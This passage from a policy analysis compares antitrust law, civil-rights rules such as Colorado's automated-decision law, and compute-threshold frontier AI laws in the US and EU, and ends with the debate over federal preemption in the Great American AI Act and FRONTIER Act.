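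| Capability thresholds | Training a model with more than a set amount of computing | Mostly state attorneys general | Large accidents and misuse, ideally before they happen |

Competition law, civil-rights law and capability thresholds mostly cover different harms. COMPAS scored defendants' risk of reoffending from a questionnaire, so no threshold based on computing power would have covered it. Competition law wouldn't have covered it either, since competing vendors could all have sold biased scores.

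### Antitrust law

Merger control lets the government ask a court to block a purchase that may substantially lessen competition. If a company has already broken antitrust law, a court can order it to sell part of its business. A court can also impose an access duty, which requires the company to supply rivals with something they need, such as data.

The Justice Department sought both of these remedies after it won its search monopoly case against Google in 2024. It asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He instead banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser and Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In a separate case,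 another federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Google also illegally monopolized parts of online advertising.

The government filed the search case in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and waited almost five years for a remedy. After a delay that long, the market the court is trying to correct may no longer exist.

Merger control has had little effect on AI partnerships because many of them aren't purchases. In 2024 Microsoft paid the startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff without buying the company. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it costly for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the providers sensitive information about the developers, but they did not accuse anyone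 of breaking the law. Elon Musk's company xAI went further in August 2025, suing Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on iPhones. That autumn, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case.

### Discrimination claims and Colorado's law

American employment law forbids deliberate discrimination and some practices that have unequal effects, even unintentionally. Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, so that the Black pass rate is 70% of the white rate. Federal guidelines generally treat a figure below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, and an employer who is sued must show that the tool is job-related and necessary. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so applicants now depend more on state law and on private suits like Derek Mobley's against Workday.

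In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious state law, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions and to carry out impact assessments, which examine in advance whom a system might harm. The law never took effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

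The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mainly requires notices and explanations. It covers software that influences decisions in areas like jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. A company must announce that it uses such software and, if a decision goes against someone, explain to them in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

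*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California rules that take effect on the same day. California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. They don't cover software that ranks job applicants if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to depart from the ranking. Colorado's law would still cover that software if the ranking made more than a trivial difference to who got the job. But California generally gives people the right to refuse an automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions that include some hiring tools.

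Colorado's law could help with a problem in the Workday case, where applicants couldn't tell whether software had rejected them. It also addresses the way vendors and employers blame each other. 葉 (2026) explains in the Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the two share liability for discrimination according to fault. A vendor is liable only if the employer used the product as intended. Rejected applicants can also ask for meaningful human review.

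Enforcement looks weak, however. Applicants can't sue under the new law itself, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. The office held a hearing on October 26, so companies will have little time to study the final rules before January.

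### How a computing threshold works

Developers can estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

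6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Training compute of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but 36% of California's, which is 10²⁶. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. To reach California's threshold, a developer would have to train a model of this size on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

New York and Illinois also set their threshold at 10²⁶. All three American laws apply their heaviest duties only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

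| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Not required by the act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
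| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Under the EU AI Act, developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. The American laws rely more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois's governor has signed SB 315.

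A company can satisfy a disclosure law without disclosing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis from the AI safety side, reports that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Bullock also expects trouble with the Illinois audits because each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be undemanding.

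### Whether computing power measures danger

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each question, and neither adds to its training computation. If lawmakers use thresholds, Hooker wants them to adjust the figure over time and combine it with other measures of risk.

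DeepSeek's January 2025 model, for example, was comparable to OpenAI's latest but fell below the EU's threshold. It was built on a system with 671 billion parameters that used only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds, but only as a first filter. Regulators can't test every model in depth, so they need an easy way to choose which ones to examine. More capable models still tend to use more computing power in training. A developer can estimate that computing power before training begins, when there is no model to test, and outsiders can check it against records of chip use. Heim and Koessler agree that computing power alone should not determine which precautions a developer must take.

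This answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a filter can be useful even if it sometimes selects a harmless model. The models it misses are a more serious problem. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission add a model below the threshold whose abilities justify it. The revenue tests in the American laws create another gap, because a laboratory that sold nothing while it worked toward superintelligence would escape the heaviest duties, however much it spent.

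### Both approaches in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines thresholds with rights-based rules. It bans some uses, such as scoring people's general social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime. The second ban doesn't cover programs like PredPol that predict where crime will occur. The Act classes other uses, including hiring, credit and much police work, as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must check the data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies, and banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system.

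The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the law. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for frontier models that August, although the Commission could not fine those models' developers until August 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems were also due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, after companies complained that technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices until August 2028.

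The delay therefore fell mainly on the protections that AI ethics advocates care about most, and job applicants have to wait another 16 months for them. This may reflect the number of companies affected, since thousands of businesses use hiring or credit software and only a few train frontier models.

### Breaking up companies in a race

Antitrust enforcement could make an AI race worse by adding competitors, for example if a court split a leading laboratory into two rivals. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals.

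Most proposals for separation would not increase the number of frontier developers. If Google had to sell its cloud business, that number would stay the same, and Anthropic would no longer rent computing from a competitor. Access duties are harder to reconcile with safety. Shared data helps smaller companies catch up, and in the same model a leader with a shorter lead takes fewer precautions. A safety researcher could therefore support separating cloud companies from AI laboratories while opposing a duty to share the means of building frontier models. A structural critic might accept the danger of a closer race to avoid depending on one company's good intentions.

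### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law also makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. If OpenAI and Google promised each other to delay their next models by six months, customers would lose six months of competition. A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, supposedly because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition was itself harmful.

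One reason for this strictness is that competitors can misuse cooperation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint pollution-control program to delay such controls, and the companies settled. AI developers could likewise agree to spend less on research and present the agreement as a safety measure.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examine how competition law, mainly European, applies to safety cooperation between AI companies. One of their cases is OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise could make a race safer, but it would also remove a competitor. Hua and Belfield recommend that companies consider competition law when they design such arrangements, for example by limiting the commercial information they exchange,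 but they don't conclude that the law forbids safety cooperation in general.

Several kinds of coordination are much safer legally. American companies may jointly ask the government to regulate them, so signing *Pacing the Frontier* would not ordinarily break antitrust law. A company may also slow down on its own because it expects rivals to respond, which is how pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The legal risk begins when companies make promises to one another, or exchange plans that a court could treat as evidence of a promise. A law requiring every developer to pause would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government.

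### Incumbents and unidentified victims

Threshold rules can favor established companies because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A $10 million audit would take 2% of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million and 0.02% for one that earned $50 billion. Exempting small developers reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since a growing company faces the full cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. The cost matters less to competition if the chips for a frontier model already cost billions, as the AI Now Institute's account of the industry implies, because few potential rivals could afford the chips but not the audit.

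Civil-rights law has a different limit because it usually compensates people after a harm, and a court needs a plaintiff who can show an injury. Suppose a company releases a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic. Everyone is worse off, but nobody can yet show an injury. After a pandemic, there might be no court able to award adequate compensation.

Rights-based law can also act early, through impact assessments. But these assessments start from a particular use, such as hiring, and a model that escapes its developer's control might cause a disaster without anyone having chosen a use for it. Capability thresholds, in turn, do not cover a small program that wrongly denies thousands of people a home. Neither kind of rule can replace the other, and a company can obey both.

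### The Great American AI Act

The conflict has practical consequences when Congress offers one kind of protection in exchange for another. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would create federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

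Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties much like those in California, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would receive $100 million a year for three years. It would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to hire one. The draft also renews a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. That law would protect a company that warned rivals about an attempt to steal its model, but not companies that agreed to delay releases.

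Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that preemption would fall most heavily on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The draft expressly preserves laws that apply to everyone and laws on how people use AI after its release. But many state laws cover both development and use. For example, a rule against chatbots encouraging children to commit suicide concerns the finished product, but the developer may be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model.

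Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect instead of its wording. The Supreme Court did so in an earlier case, finding that California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By that reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt both a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's new law. His claim about Colorado seems too sweeping, because requiring notice to a rejected tenant clearly regulates the use of AI. The law's requirement that developers describe their training data and their products' known limitations is more likely to be preempted.

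More than 100 organizations and a few state legislators opposed the draft in a letter of June 18, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The organizations included the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, large unions such as the Service Employees International Union, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. They argued that companies could describe almost any rule about an AI system's behavior as a rule about development. Even a weak claim might deter an attorney general with a small budget from spending years in court against some of the world's richest companies. They also objected that the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe".

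Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the other critics, and two technology trade associations among the supporters. Obernolte and Trahan say a single national standard would spare companies a patchwork of state rules. But according to the letter, states have passed few such laws and have deliberately made them similar.

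Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He argues that federal agencies have far more capacity than states to write and enforce technical rules, and that officials improvise when there is no statute. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects mainly that preemption would block the stronger state laws he expects between 2027 and 2029.

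The two fields were therefore mostly on the same side, though they might not accept the same compromise. Bullock believes that most people in AI safety would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only the three state frontier laws. The letter's signers want Congress to pass the bill's useful parts without preempting any state laws, at least until Congress offers far stronger protection in every area where it would override the states. For a union or a civil-rights group, a good federal audit of frontier models would do little to make up for losing a state rule on hiring software.

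### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced it on July 23 and that it went to two House committees. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state laws that protect minors or regulate businesses that use AI, so Colorado's law would be much safer from preemption.

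According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the developer could challenge either order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would discourage improvised measures like the one against Fable 5.

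The standard for ordinary audits is closer to utilitarianism. An auditor would ask whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test even if its owners gained most of the profit and everyone else shared the danger, so a structural critic would ask who gets the benefits.

The White House has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On July 1, 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. As of late November, Congress had not passed a law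 to settle whether states can regulate AI.

On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one did. This is close to what the letter's signers had asked for. If the June draft had set a floor, Illinois could have kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that the draft gives companies 15 days to report. Someone would still have to decide which law was more protective when, for example, a state set a shorter deadline but exempted more companies. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027, when Trahan's party will control the House.
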